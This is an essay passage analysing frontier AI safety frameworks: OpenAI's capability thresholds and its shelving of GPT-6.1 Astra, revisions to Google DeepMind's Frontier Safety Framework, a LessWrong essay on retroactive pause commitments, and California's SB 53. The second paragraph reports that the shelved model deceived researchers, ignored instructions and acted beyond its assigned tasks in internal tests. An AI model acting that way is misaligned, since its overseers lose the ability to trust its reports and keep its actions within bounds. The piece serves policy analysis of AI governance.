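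OpenAI reached one of its highest thresholds in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had critical hacking abilities. It had come to this conclusion only the night before. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The 2023 rules would have let OpenAI continue developing such a model only if safeguards brought its risk below critical, so whether the launch was consistent with those rules depends on how well the safeguards worked.

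On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

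By this point OpenAI was no longer uncertain about how its standard would affect it. It had built the model and knew what it would lose by shelving it, yet it still followed the standard. That is evidence against the view that companies always abandon their safety rules once the rules cost them money. But the cost was limited, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it still had new products to sell. A model that deceives its makers and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and customers might have punished OpenAI for selling it. A threshold for dangerous capabilities tests a company's resolve more, because the model that crosses it may be the one customers want most.

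### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The company named "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks, but at first did not say which precautions went with which level. If a model reached an early-warning level before the precautions were ready, the company would either pause further development or deployment or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it could keep its promise without stopping.

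In the second version of its framework, released in February 2025, Google DeepMind added that some precautions would benefit society much less unless every relevant developer took them, and that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies therefore now tie at least some of their duties to what their competitors do.

Some revisions have tightened the rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind sharpened its framework's definitions of the critical levels to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these and a higher security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its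 own judgment with little outside accountability. Adding a threshold does little to restrain a developer if the developer alone decides whether its models have crossed it.

### Promises from the past and plans in law

One response to all these revisions is to hold companies to promises they might have made years ago. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if, among other things, an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. It argues that models have since done everything on the list or come close, so companies should pause now. Many sceptics might have signed such a promise in 2020, for the same reason that the executive signed hers. But anyone writing the list today can pick triggers they know models have already met. A real promise from 2020 would carry more weight, because its triggers would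 have been chosen without that knowledge.

California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force by requiring large developers to follow the risk plans they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have each kept their legal duties in a separate document. Anthropic says it handles such laws in "separate compliance frameworks", and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. California can fine a developer for breaking its published plan, but where a developer's voluntary policy goes further than that plan, the developer can usually rewrite the policy if its board agrees.
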